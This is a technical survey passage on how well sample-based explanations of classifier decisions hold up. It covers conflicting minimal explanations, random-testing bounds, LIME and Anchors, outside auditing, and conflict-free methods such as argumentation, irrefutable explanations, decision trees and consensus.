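Minimality also rules out monotonicity if every instance must get a valid explanation. In the earlier four-point example, the method must explain the class of 00 by "$f_2 = 0$" at first, but must switch to the whole instance once 10 joins the sample. So a customer who asks about the same decision again later could get a different explanation, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

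The next table shows what some simple methods can guarantee for every sample. Each method returns only parts of the instance that are valid on the sample.

| What the method returns | Success | Coherence | Minimal on the sample | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every valid explanation | yes | no | no | no |
| Every minimal valid explanation | yes | no | yes | no |
| Abductive explanations from the whole feature space | yes | yes | no | yes |
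| The whole instance | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |

As the theorem requires, no row has a "yes" in all of the first three columns. Abductive explanations are minimal over the whole feature space, but they don't count as minimal here because the sample may lack the counterexamples that make some of their literals necessary. A correct explanation therefore sometimes needs literals that look redundant on the sample, such as "gives no milk" in the explanation of the crow.

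For methods whose explanations are valid parts of the instance, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prove that the incompatibilities they found are the only basic ones among their axioms. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) have since also proved impossibility theorems for counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the decision.

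Success, coherence and minimality cannot all be kept, and Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui would give up minimality first. They would keep success because legislators have given people a right to an explanation, and coherence because incoherent explanations include false ones. Without minimality, an explanation may contain unnecessary information, which seems a smaller fault than being false or missing.

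This is a good argument for a bank that must answer every refused applicant, but a weaker one for a developer who is studying a model and might accept having no explanation for some instances, the compromise Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier chose. The length the method adds also matters. Returning the whole instance satisfies both success and coherence, but the applicant learns nothing from it. For the crow and the antelope, one extra literal is enough, because "has feathers and gives no milk" can never fit the same animal as "gives milk".

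## How the number and choice of sampled instances affect agreement

If the sample is the whole feature space, minimal explanations are all correct and so do not conflict. A larger sample should therefore reduce conflicts, but it may have to be far larger than any real dataset. The source of the sampled instances also matters, because it determines which counterexamples a test can find.

### Conflicts in random portions of the feature space

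Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier measured how quickly conflicts disappear as the sample grows. They used five datasets small enough to list every possible instance, including shortened versions of the adult and recidivism data. For each dataset, they built the whole feature space, shuffled it and kept a portion as the sample. They generated every minimal explanation that was valid on that sample and counted those that conflicted with no other. The table gives the percentage of explanations without conflicts.

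| Dataset | 25% of the space sampled | 50% sampled | 75% sampled | 87.5% sampled | 93.75% sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.00 | 0.52 | 7.78 | 27.36 | 50.48 |
| diabetes | 0.01 | 1.01 | 13.18 | 37.60 | 60.36 |
| lending | 0.02 | 0.85 | 13.76 | 41.51 | 66.66 |
| titanic | 0.00 | 3.48 | 16.39 | 32.63 | 50.74 |
| recidivism | 0.00 | 0.04 | 2.84 | 16.03 | 38.96 |

When the sample covered an eighth of the feature space, the percentage rounded to zero on every dataset. For the chess dataset described earlier, an eighth of the space would be 8.6 billion positions, while the dataset contains 3,196.

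Two explanations that are valid on the same sample can conflict only at instances outside it, because a sampled instance that fitted both would be a counterexample to one of them. An explanation therefore cannot conflict with another if the sample contains every instance that fits it. The rise is steep near the end because this becomes likely only when the sample covers most of the space. For an explanation that fits eight instances, the chance that the sample contains them all is about $0.5^8$, or 0.4%, when the sample is half of the space, 10% when it is three-quarters, and 60% when it is 93.75%.

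These figures are close to those for the diabetes data. The match is only rough, because explanations differ in how many instances they fit and a missing instance doesn't always cause a conflict. But it suggests that most explanations without conflicts fit few instances. If an explanation fits 32 instances, even a sample of 93.75% of the space would include all of them only 13% of the time.

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier read the table as showing how rarely a small sample yields correct explanations. But correct explanations can have conflicts too, as in the hiking example, and sometimes all of them do. Take a classifier with two binary features that simply copies $f_1$, and a sample containing only 01, with class 0, and 10, with class 1. There are four minimal explanations:

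| Explanation | Class it explains | Correct? | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 = 0$ | 0 | yes | $f_2 = 0$, at 00 |
| $f_2 = 1$ | 0 | no | $f_1 = 1$, at 11 |
| $f_1 = 1$ | 1 | yes | $f_2 = 1$, at 11 |
| $f_2 = 0$ | 1 | no | $f_1 = 0$, at 00 |

Half of these explanations are correct, but none is free of conflict. In the earlier four-point example, both explanations were coherent but false. The percentages in the experiment are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of correct explanations. The researchers knew the class of every instance, so they could have counted the correct explanations directly, which would have been more informative.

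With half of the feature space sampled, at least 96% of the explanations in the experiment conflicted with another explanation, so at least one of the two was false.

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier caution that real inputs may fill only a small part of the feature space, though this is usually hard to know. If they do, a dataset could contain most of the combinations that ever occur and still cover only a tiny fraction of the space. Many of the conflicts would then involve inputs that never occur in practice.

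### What a random test can establish

A random test needs far fewer instances if the tester accepts a statistical answer. Suppose the tester repeatedly draws instances that fit a rule, and let $p$ be the probability that such an instance gets a different class. Then $n$ independent draws contain no counterexample with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, the probability of finding no counterexample falls below 5% once the failure rate $p$ exceeds about 0.3%. So a tester who finds no counterexample in 1,000 matching instances can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This holds regardless of how complicated the classifier is or how large the feature space is.

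A low failure rate can still leave many counterexamples. If a rule leaves 15 binary features free, there are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ ways to complete it. If all are equally likely, a failure rate of 0.3% allows about 98 counterexamples. For the chess rule with three literals, the same rate allows about 26 million.

Random draws are also an inefficient way to prove a rule correct. If only one of the 32,768 completions is a counterexample, it takes about 98,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding it, because many draws repeat earlier ones. Trying every completion once would take a third as many queries and show for certain whether the rule is correct.

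The 0.3% also applies only to the distribution that produced the draws. Suppose all the counterexamples share two particular values, and the sampler picks each value 5% of the time, independently. Both values occur together in 0.25% of draws, so about 8% of the time, none of 1,000 draws has both. But a quarter of all completions, 8,192 of the 32,768, have both values.

Only instances that match the explanation count in this calculation. In the earlier example, where a LIME explanation lists five numeric features, only about five of the 5,000 sampled instances fall within all five ranges. If none of those five is a counterexample, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 45%.

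The calculation also assumes that the tester chose the rule before drawing the sample. An explainer that tries 1,000 rules on the same sample is more likely to find one without counterexamples by chance. To keep 95% confidence for all the rules together, the limit has to rise from 0.3% to about 1%. Testing the chosen rule on fresh instances avoids this problem.

### One shared sample or a new one for each instance

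LIME and Anchors draw new instances for every decision they explain. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui instead assume one dataset, which contains all the instances to be explained. One decision can therefore be a counterexample to the explanation of another.

Suppose a sample contains one accepted applicant and one refused applicant. A rule that explains the acceptance but also fits the refused applicant isn't valid on the sample, because the refused applicant is a counterexample. A valid rule therefore can't explain both decisions, and the explanation of one decision can't be part of the explanation of the other. Explanations can conflict only when neither contains the other, as with "gives milk" and "has feathers".

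With separate neighbourhoods, even the same rule can explain two classes. Take the classifier that assigns class 1 exactly when its two features differ, and suppose an explainer tests each instance only against the copy with $f_1$ changed:

| Instance explained | Class | Altered copy | Class of copy | Minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 10 | 1 | $f_1 = 0$ |
| 01 | 1 | 11 | 0 | $f_1 = 0$ |

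Each explanation is valid on its own neighbourhood. If the explainer had sampled all four instances together, 01 would have refuted the first explanation and 00 the second.

LIME can produce this result too, because two applicants whose features all fall into the same ranges get the same weights for "refused", even if the classifier accepts one of them. The weights for "accepted" have the same sizes but opposite signs. Both applicants therefore get the same list of top features when the weights are ranked by size, ignoring sign.

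On tabular data, Anchors is better protected against giving two applicants the same anchor for opposite decisions. The samples it draws to test a rule depend only on the rule, and under one distribution a rule can't have a precision of 0.95 for two different classes. The problem should therefore arise only if an estimate is badly wrong or no rule reaches the threshold. Anchors loses this protection on text because it makes its samples by changing words in the text it is explaining.

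Separate neighbourhoods let the explainer concentrate its queries where they matter. For example, Anchors can draw 1,000 instances that fit a narrow rule, while a shared sample might contain only five. But a separate neighbourhood isn't always concentrated near the instance. Knab and colleagues list poor locality as a distinct problem with LIME, where the perturbed points may not represent the decision boundary near the instance.

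Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured this effect with a small neural network that separates two classes of artificial points on a plane. For each of 50 points near the boundary, Burger drew 3,000 points around it from a bell curve and fitted a simple logistic model to the network's answers. The squared difference between the two models' probabilities averaged 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they had little effect on the overall average. Drawing more points in the same way would not change this proportion. This is a hard case because Burger chose points where the network was almost undecided, but those may be the decisions people most want explained.

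An explainer could get some of both advantages by storing all its neighbourhoods together. With LIME's default settings, explaining 1,000 decisions already produces five million classified instances, and each could help test the other explanations. But when new applicants arrive later, adding them to the shared sample may refute an explanation that the bank has already sent to somebody else.

### Perturbed, training and realistic instances

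Training data is the easiest sample to get, and all its instances really occurred. But it can't reveal counterexamples with possible combinations of values that nobody recorded. Explanations based on it may also reflect the data more than the classifier. In the zoo example, any two classifiers that get all 101 animals right have the same sample-based explanations, even if they would classify other animals differently.

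A perturbed sample can fill some of these gaps, as in the hiking example, but most of its instances may be unlike any the classifier will be used on. In one of Burger's tests, on five numeric features from the adult income data, 73% of the instances produced by adding Gaussian noise were physically impossible. Most of these had a negative capital gain or loss. When a person's true values are both zero, independent noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three-quarters of the copies. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better.

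LIME's own sampler produced far fewer impossible instances in a second test, which used six features of the income data, two of them numeric. Only 0.2% broke a physical limit, for example by having negative working hours. Many more were unusual, which Burger defined as being further from a set of real records than about 90% of other real records were.

Burger then used LIME's fitting procedure to explain 250 predictions of a random forest, changing only the sample. The reference sample consisted of real records similar to that of the person whose prediction was being explained. The third column of the table gives the share of explanations whose most important feature differed from the one found with the reference sample. The last column gives the surrogate's average squared error on 50 similar records that were not used to fit it.

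| Sample | Unusual instances | Different top feature | Error on similar real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real records (reference) | 4.2% | – | 0.0064 |
| Similar real records, drawn again | 4.2% | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Similar real records, every feature shuffled | 4.8% | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 35.9% | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

Changing the source of the sample changed the main reason given for nine out of ten decisions. Neither explanation is necessarily wrong, because each describes the forest's average behaviour over a different population. The error column favours the real records because Burger tested the surrogates on records of the same kind. LIME's sampler also spreads its instances more widely, so the difference isn't due only to unusual combinations. Burger turned off LIME's usual division of numbers into ranges, so the default version might behave differently.

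The shuffled records are a cleaner comparison because shuffling keeps each feature's values and changes only how they combine. Using them changed the top feature in 20% of cases, compared with 8% for drawing a new sample, and the surrogate's error barely changed. Surrogates can therefore fit the forest about equally well and still rank different features highest.

Using only realistic instances also has a drawback. Of the real records that Burger held back, 10.1% were unusual, compared with 4.2% of the reference samples. The reference samples therefore contained too few unusual people, so counterexamples among them would be easy to miss.

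Realistic samples can also hide which features the classifier uses. The following loan example adapts an abstract one by Cooper and Amgoud. Suppose a bank's classifier refuses applicants exactly when they are unemployed. Everybody with a job has a payslip, and some unemployed people still have one from an old job. Among possible applicants, "no payslip" therefore guarantees refusal, although the classifier ignores payslips. An applicant who acts on this explanation and finds an old payslip will be refused again.

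A perturbed sample includes an impossible applicant who has a job but no payslip. The classifier accepts this applicant, which shows that having no payslip isn't enough for a rejection. Cooper and Amgoud's preference for explanations that fit more instances also favours "unemployed" over "no payslip", because "unemployed" also fits unemployed people with old payslips. If the sample contains no such people, the two explanations fit the same instances and neither is preferred.

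The best sample therefore depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know how the bank treats people like them needs realistic instances, while an engineer who wants to know which features the classifier uses needs some unrealistic ones. Burger recommends stating which population an explanation is meant to describe, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises reporting how the explainer perturbed its inputs and what constraints it applied. Without this information, a reader can't tell which instances a precision of 0.95 applies to.

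### Checking explanations from outside

So far, the tester has been able to query the classifier at will. Refused applicants usually can't, and they may have reason to distrust a company that explains its own decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study what a regulator or a group of users could check by pooling the decisions and explanations they have received. These auditors see the decisions and explanations for a random set of people, but can't choose which inputs to test.

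In their setting, an explanation at $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to match the real classifier $f$ there. For an anchor, the region is the set of instances that fit the rule, and $g_x$ always predicts the same class. The *local loss* is the share of people in the region for whom the explanation gives the wrong class:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\bigr].$$

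Here $\mu$ is the distribution of real people. For an anchor, the local loss is 1 minus its precision, with precision measured on real people instead of perturbed instances. The auditor picks a threshold $\gamma$, such as 5%, and tries to estimate the share of explanations with a local loss of at least $\gamma$.

The difficulty depends mainly on the size of the regions. To judge an explanation, the auditor needs to see decisions about other people in the same region. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that a random person falls in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing method there are a classifier and a set of box-shaped rules on which it fails at least a third of the time, if the number of people is at most

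$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\varepsilon}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the larger of two error tolerances, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

They also give a method that succeeds with roughly

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

people, ignoring constants and logarithms. The tolerance $\varepsilon_1$ applies to the threshold and $\varepsilon_2$ to the estimated share. With $\gamma = 0.05$, $\varepsilon_1 = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.02$, this is about 100,000 people if every rule covers at least 10% of the population, and about ten million if some rules cover only 0.1%.

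Regions can be much smaller than that when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lies on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that applies within a ball around that point either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, which is less than a billionth when there are 20 features.

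Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect anchors to remain checkable on tabular data with few features, because Anchors looks for rules with high coverage. The lower bound is also a worst-case result and requires some continuous data, so it doesn't directly cover the finite feature spaces used for abductive explanations. An auditor who could choose inputs could generate 1,000 instances that fit a rule, however rarely the rule applies, and use the earlier calculation. They likewise conclude that auditors need more access to the model.

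Even without that access, outsiders can compare explanations with each other. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe earlier work by Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz that checks whether people with identical explanations got identical decisions. That check would catch a rule used to explain both an acceptance and a refusal. The coherence test also catches conflicts between different rules. But outsiders can't estimate from a conflict how many people the false explanation misleads.

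### Do more explanations help?

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, by Bhattacharjee, von Luxburg and three colleagues, shows that even collecting many explanations can fail to reveal how a classifier works as a whole. Its test starts with all the classifiers that a user considers possible and keeps only those that agree with both the decision and its explanation. The explanation is *informative* if, on a random set of other inputs, the remaining classifiers can produce fewer patterns of classes than the decision alone would allow.

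An anchor with a precision below 1 fails this test if the classifier may be a decision tree of any depth. The same is true of any finite number of such anchors, as long as they don't overlap. A deep enough tree can assign any combination of classes to a finite set of inputs, and its outputs elsewhere can be set so that every anchor has the stated precision.

This standard is demanding because it counts only what the user can rule out with certainty. An anchor with a true precision of 0.99 still correctly predicts the class of a random matching instance 99% of the time, if the instance is drawn from the distribution used to measure the precision. The paper leaves such probabilistic conclusions to future work.

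Telling users the maximum depth of the tree would help, because a tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves and so can't have exceptions everywhere. A precision of exactly 1 would also be enough, but random testing can't show that a rule has no exceptions. After 1,000 matching instances without a counterexample, the true precision could still be 0.998.

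## Sample-based methods that prevent conflicting explanations

A sample-based method can't simultaneously explain every sampled instance, keep every explanation minimal on the sample and prevent all conflicts. A method that prevents conflicts must therefore leave some instances unexplained or include literals that look unnecessary on the sample. Four methods prevent conflicts and make this choice in different ways. Only one, which uses an operation called consensus, guarantees that its explanations are true of the classifier.

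### Argumentation

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier use ideas from argumentation theory, which studies how to choose among claims that contradict each other. Their method first collects all the minimal explanations of the sampled instances. It then finds every *stable extension*, a set of explanations that don't conflict with each other and to which no other explanation can be added without causing a conflict.

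There are usually several stable extensions, and explanations from different ones can conflict. The method selects some of these extensions by a fixed rule, such as taking the largest, and keeps only the explanations that belong to every selected extension. The explanations it keeps therefore all belong to the same extension and can't conflict.

Their seven-instance example from earlier, with four binary features and three classes, shows how this works. These are its eight minimal explanations:

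| | Explanation | Class | Sampled instances that fit | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $f_3 = 0, f_4 = 0$ | 0 | 0100 | D, F |
| B | $f_1 = 0, f_2 = 1, f_4 = 0$ | 0 | 0100 | E, H |
| C | $f_3 = 1, f_4 = 1$ | 1 | 0011, 0111 | F |
| D | $f_2 = 0$ | 1 | 0010, 0011 | A, F, G |
| E | $f_1 = 0, f_3 = 1$ | 1 | 0010, 0011, 0111 | B, H |
| F | $f_1 = 1$ | 2 | 1101, 1110 | A, C, D |
| G | $f_3 = 0, f_4 = 1$ | 2 | 0101, 1101 | D |
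| H | $f_2 = 1, f_3 = 1, f_4 = 0$ | 2 | 1110 | B, E |

B, E and H conflict only with one another, so every stable extension contains exactly one of them. Each extension also contains one of three groups of the remaining explanations, {A, C, G}, {C, D} or {F, G}, so there are nine stable extensions. The next table shows which explanations the method keeps under different selection rules.

| Extensions selected | How many | Explanations kept | Instances explained |
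|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 9 | none | 0 of 7 |
| Those with the most explanations | 3 | A, C, G | 5 of 7 |
| Those that cover the most classes | 3 | A, C, G | 5 of 7 |
| Those that cover the most instances | 3 | G | 2 of 7 |
| Those that cover the most instances and, among these, the most classes | 2 | A, C, G | 5 of 7 |

The strictest rule selects every extension, so it keeps only the explanations that nothing attacks. Amgoud had already proposed this version in 2021, but it produces no explanations here.

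In this example, selecting the extensions that cover the most instances explains only two decisions, because three extensions tie at six of the seven instances and G is the only explanation they share. Any one of the three would explain six instances without conflict, but there is no basis in the sample for choosing one over the others.

Selected explanations can still be false. Four of the 16 possible instances fit A, including 1100, which is not in the sample. If the classifier assigns 1100 to class 1, A is false.

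Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier tested four of the rules on the five datasets from their experiment on conflicts. The table gives the percentage of instances that got an explanation.

| Dataset | All extensions | Most classes | Most explanations | Most instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0 | 0 | 40 | 14 |
| diabetes | 0 | 0 | 60 | 36 |
| titanic | 0 | 0 | 43 | 81 |
| recidivism | 0 | 0 | 48 | 96 |
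| lending | 0 | 0 | 48 | 42 |

Selecting by classes failed because these datasets have only two classes. Presumably nearly every extension covers both, so the rule excludes almost none. Neither of the two better rules consistently outperforms the other. On the adult data, selecting by instances left about six people in seven without an explanation, perhaps because of ties like the one in the example. The percentages count every explained instance, whether or not the explanation is true.

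The method can also discard correct explanations. Suppose the sample for the earlier two-feature classifier, which copies $f_1$, contains only 01 and 10. Two of the four minimal explanations are correct and two are false, but the sample supports them equally, and every rule in the table discards all four. Querying the classifier on 00 and 11 would show which are correct. An explainer that can query the classifier would probably do better to test the instances where explanations conflict than to choose among extensions.

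Computing time is another obstacle, because the method needs every minimal explanation of every sampled instance and then the stable extensions, and both lists can grow exponentially.

### Irrefutable explanations

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui do not require explanations to be minimal, so that every instance can have one. They call an explanation *irrefutable* if it is valid on the sample and does not conflict with any other valid explanation, minimal or not.

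Every instance has at least one irrefutable explanation, which is the complete instance. Another explanation is consistent with the complete instance only if it is part of that instance. Such a part cannot explain a different class, because the instance itself would be a counterexample in the sample.

Consider a sample of three instances with two binary features, in which 00 and 10 have class 0 and 11 has class 1.

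| Valid explanation | Class | Conflicts with | Irrefutable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 = 0$ | 0 | $f_2 = 1$, at 01 | no |
| $f_2 = 0$ | 0 | nothing | yes |
| $f_2 = 1$ | 1 | $f_1 = 0$, at 01 | no |
| Any complete instance | 0 or 1 | nothing | yes |

Instances 00 and 10 both get the short explanation "$f_2 = 0$". The only irrefutable explanation of 11 is the whole instance, whereas the strictest form of argumentation would leave 11 unexplained.

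The zoo data shows how long these explanations can get. Adding "no feathers" to "gives milk" stops the antelope's explanation from conflicting with the crow's, which is "has feathers". But the antelope's explanation must also be incompatible with every other valid explanation of a bird, fish, reptile or other non-mammal, however long or strange. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui found an irrefutable explanation with 14 of the 16 literals, leaving out only fins and whether the animal is domestic. Removing any of the 14 would allow a conflict, though a different set of literals might be shorter.

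The method can check an explanation $E$ of the antelope for conflicts without listing all valid explanations. For each sampled animal of another class, it removes the animal's literals that contradict $E$ and checks whether the remaining literals are a valid explanation of that animal's class. If they are, they conflict with $E$. Otherwise, no subset of them can be valid either, because a subset fits at least as many animals.

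With $m$ instances and $n$ features, one such test takes up to about $m^2n$ steps. Starting from the whole instance and trying to drop each literal takes $n$ tests, or up to about $m^2n^2$ steps. That is 2.6 million steps for the zoo and a trillion for 10,000 instances with 100 features. FastAXp, which ignores conflicts, needs about a million steps for the larger sample.

The name "irrefutable" is too strong, because it means only that no other explanation from the same sample conflicts with this one. In the earlier four-point example, "$f_2 = 0$" is a false explanation of 00, even though it is irrefutable on the sample of 00 and 01.

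New instances can also remove an irrefutable explanation without being counterexamples to it. Suppose the sample contains 00 with class 0 and 10 with class 1, so "$f_1 = 0$" is an irrefutable explanation of 00. Adding 11 with class 1 makes "$f_2 = 1$" a valid explanation of class 1, which conflicts with "$f_1 = 0$" at 01. The method must now explain 00 by the whole instance, even though 11 has $f_1 = 1$ and so isn't a counterexample to the old explanation. In other cases, new instances refute a competing explanation, and the method can return a shorter explanation.

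### Explaining a decision tree instead

Another way to prevent conflicts is to replace the classifier with a decision tree that agrees with it on every sampled instance, and then explain the tree. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui show that such a tree always exists. A tree-building algorithm can keep splitting the sample until every leaf contains only one class, even if this overfits the data. With binary features, building the tree takes about $mn^2$ steps.

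This method uses one tree for all the sampled instances and requires it to match them exactly, whereas LIME fits a new surrogate for each decision and accepts some error. The method's explanations can't conflict because they are correct sufficient reasons for the tree's decisions.

Explanations of a tree are easy to check. A set of literals guarantees the tree's class if it contradicts some test on every path that leads to a different class. The path an instance follows is always a sufficient reason, but it often contains unnecessary tests, which the method can drop one at a time.

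Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui applied ID3, a standard tree-building algorithm, to the zoo data. ID3 put milk at the top of the tree because milk separates all the mammals from the other animals. The antelope's explanation is therefore "gives milk", a single literal, whereas its irrefutable explanation has 14. The crow's explanation is "gives no milk and has feathers", so the two animals' explanations don't conflict.

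A different tree could test for feathers first. It would explain the crow by "has feathers" and the antelope by "has no feathers and gives milk". Both trees can classify all 101 animals correctly, since none of the animals has feathers and also gives milk. The first tree would classify an animal with both features as a mammal, and the second would classify it as a bird. ID3 selected the first tree because of how the sampled animals are distributed, without querying the classifier on such an animal. If the classifier would classify it as a bird, the explanation "gives milk" is false.

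The choice can be completely arbitrary. In the sample containing only 01 and 10, both features separate the two classes perfectly. If the classifier copies $f_1$, a tree that splits on $f_1$ gives two correct explanations, but one that splits on $f_2$ gives two false ones. Argumentation would return nothing, and the irrefutable method would return the whole instances.

Methods that don't use a tree can have the same weakness. If a method explains every sampled instance without conflicts, its explanations describe a possible classifier, though not necessarily the real one. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui show that a list of at most $m$ if-then rules can express this classifier. The explanations therefore imply guesses about instances outside the sample, unless they fit none of them. The tree makes these guesses explicit, so someone with access to the classifier can test them on random new instances.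 Even if the tree and the classifier rarely disagree, an explanation that fits very few instances could still be wrong about most of them.

The zoo comparison also favours the tree, because one feature identifies all mammals. A tree that must match thousands of a neural network's predictions may need long paths, which could make its explanations much longer. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui don't report tests on other datasets. If the sample grows, the new tree may differ from the old one, which can change the explanation of a decision someone has already received.

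### Consensus

Mencía and colleagues avoid guessing about unseen instances. Their example has three binary features and a sample of six instances. The table also includes the two instances missing from the sample.

| Instance | Class | Fits "$f_1 = 0$" | Fits "$f_2 = 0, f_3 = 0$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 001 | 0 | yes | no |
| 011 | 0 | yes | no |
| 100 | 0 | no | yes |
| 101 | 1 | no | no |
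| 110 | 1 | no | no |
| 010 | not in the sample | yes | no |
| 111 | not in the sample | no | no |

The target is 000. Two sampled instances, 101 and 110, have the other class. The first differs from the target on $f_1$ and $f_3$, and the second differs on $f_1$ and $f_2$. The minimal explanations are therefore "$f_1 = 0$" and "$f_2 = 0, f_3 = 0$". A method that prefers short explanations would return "$f_1 = 0$".

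But "$f_1 = 0$" also fits 010, whose class nobody has checked. If the classifier assigns 010 to class 1, this explanation is false. It also conflicts with another explanation from the same sample, because "$f_2 = 1, f_3 = 0$" is a valid explanation of 110 and fits 010 too. The longer explanation of 000, "$f_2 = 0, f_3 = 0$", fits only 000 and 100. Both are in the sample with class 0, so this explanation can't have a counterexample anywhere.

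Consensus is an operation from propositional logic, which logicians have studied since the 1930s. It takes several explanations of one class, one for each possible value of some feature, and combines them into an explanation that no longer mentions that feature. In the example, it works as follows:

1. The method starts with the complete sampled instances of class 0, since each of them is a correct explanation of its own class.
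2. It combines 000 and 100, which differ only on $f_1$. Whatever value $f_1$ takes, one of the two applies, so "$f_2 = 0, f_3 = 0$" is enough.
3. It combines 000 and 001 in the same way to get "$f_1 = 0, f_2 = 0$", and 001 and 011 to get "$f_1 = 0, f_3 = 1$".
4. It tries to combine these results further. "$f_2 = 0, f_3 = 0$" and "$f_1 = 0, f_3 = 1$" cover both values of $f_3$, but together they give only "$f_1 = 0, f_2 = 0$", which it already has.

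The method never reaches "$f_1 = 0$" because that would require 010. To remove a feature with three values, the method needs three explanations, one for each value, and their remaining literals must not contradict each other.

### Which explanations are certain to survive new data

Mencía and colleagues prove that consensus gives exactly the explanations that no new data can refute. Let $E$ be an explanation that is valid on the sample $S$. It is certain to stay valid, however the sample grows, if and only if

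$$\{y \in \mathbb{F} : E \subseteq y\} \subseteq S.$$

In words, the sample must already contain every instance that fits the explanation. The proof has two parts.

Suppose first that the sample contains every instance that fits $E$. These instances all have the class being explained, because $E$ is valid on the sample. New instances can't refute $E$, because any counterexample would have to fit $E$ and so would already be in the sample.

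Suppose some instance $u$ fits $E$ but is not in the sample. As explained earlier, a classifier can agree with the sample and still assign $u$ to a different class. Adding $u$ to the sample would then refute $E$, so $E$ is not certain to remain valid as the sample grows.

Consensus can reach every explanation that meets this condition. If the sample contains all the instances that fit $E$, the method can combine them over one free feature at a time until only the literals of $E$ remain. It can't reach any other explanation, because every instance that fits a combined explanation also fits one of the explanations it was made from, and the method starts with only the sampled instances.

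Since the sample could grow to include the whole feature space, an explanation that is guaranteed to stay valid as the sample grows is also guaranteed to be correct. Consensus explanations are therefore coherent too. They also can't conflict with another method's explanation if it is valid on the same sample.

An explanation can be correct without this guarantee. For example, if the classifier assigns 010 to class 0, "$f_1 = 0$" is correct, but the consensus method will not return it until the sample includes 010.

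### What the guarantee costs

To check an explanation, the consensus method counts the sampled instances that fit it and have the right class. This count must equal the number of possible combinations of values for the features outside the explanation. In the example, "$f_1 = 0$" fails because it has only three of the four instances it needs, while "$f_2 = 0, f_3 = 0$" passes because it has both of the instances it needs. The check takes one pass through the sample.

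With $n$ binary features, an explanation with $k$ literals needs $2^{n-k}$ sampled instances, so every literal it drops doubles the requirement. For 20 features, the numbers are:

| Literals in the explanation | Sampled instances required |
|---|---|
| 19 | 2 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 1 | 524,288 |

Confirming an explanation requires querying the particular instances that fit it, and a random sample of the same size is far less useful. In this feature space, querying the 32,768 instances that fit a five-literal explanation could confirm it. A random sample of that size covers one thirty-second of the space, so each of the 20 instances that differ from a given target on one feature has a 1 in 32 chance of being included. On average, the sample contains fewer than one instance that could justify dropping a literal. Dropping two literals together requires three particular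 instances, and the sample would contain such a trio for fewer than 1% of targets.

Real data is also limited because many of the required instances can't exist. The antelope's 14-literal irrefutable explanation doesn't specify whether the animal has fins. To guarantee that the explanation is correct, the sample would need a four-legged animal that lives on land and has fins. A classifier might classify that animal as a fish, so even this long explanation is not certain to be correct. "Not domestic" is easier to drop, because that requires only a domestic mammal that otherwise matches the antelope in the data, as a goat might.

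In the worst case, finding the shortest consensus explanation is much easier than finding the shortest explanation that is only valid on the sample. If an explanation is guaranteed, the sample must contain an instance that matches the explanation's literals and differs from the target in every other feature. The method can therefore compare the target with each sampled instance of the same class, take the literals they share and check whether these pass the count.

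In the six-row example, 001 shares $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = 0$ with the target, and this set of values passes. The set shared by 100, $f_2 = 0$ and $f_3 = 0$, also passes. 011 shares only $f_1 = 0$, which fails. The two passing sets and the target itself give three guaranteed explanations. A decision has at most as many guaranteed explanations as the sample has instances, and finding them all, including the shortest, takes about $m^2n$ steps.

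### How long consensus explanations are in practice

Mencía and colleagues tested the method on the zoo, chess and car datasets after removing duplicate rows. This left 59 of the 101 zoo animals.

| | Zoo | Chess | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 16 | 36 | 6 |
| Distinct instances | 59 | 3,196 | 1,728 (all possible) |
| Average number of explanations per instance | 3.03 | 11.86 | 24.12 |
| Average length of the shortest explanation | 14.98 | 33.68 | 2.10 |
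| Shortest explanation of any instance | 14 | 31 | 1 |
| Average time per instance (seconds) | 0.0005 | 2.13 | 0.22 |

The times cover finding all the consensus explanations of an instance and an additional analysis of its individual features.

On the zoo and chess data, the explanations are almost as long as the instances. Sixteen of the 59 animals have no guaranteed explanation shorter than their complete description. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues used CovAXp to obtain explanations that averaged only 2.48 literals across a different collection of datasets, but these are valid only on the sample.

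A better algorithm couldn't make the chess explanations short. Leaving eleven binary features free would require 2,048 instances, and leaving twelve free would require 4,096, more than the dataset has. Every guaranteed explanation must therefore contain at least 25 of the 36 literals, even if the dataset held the most useful positions possible. The car explanations are short because that dataset contains the whole feature space, so the method finds exactly the set of correct explanations.

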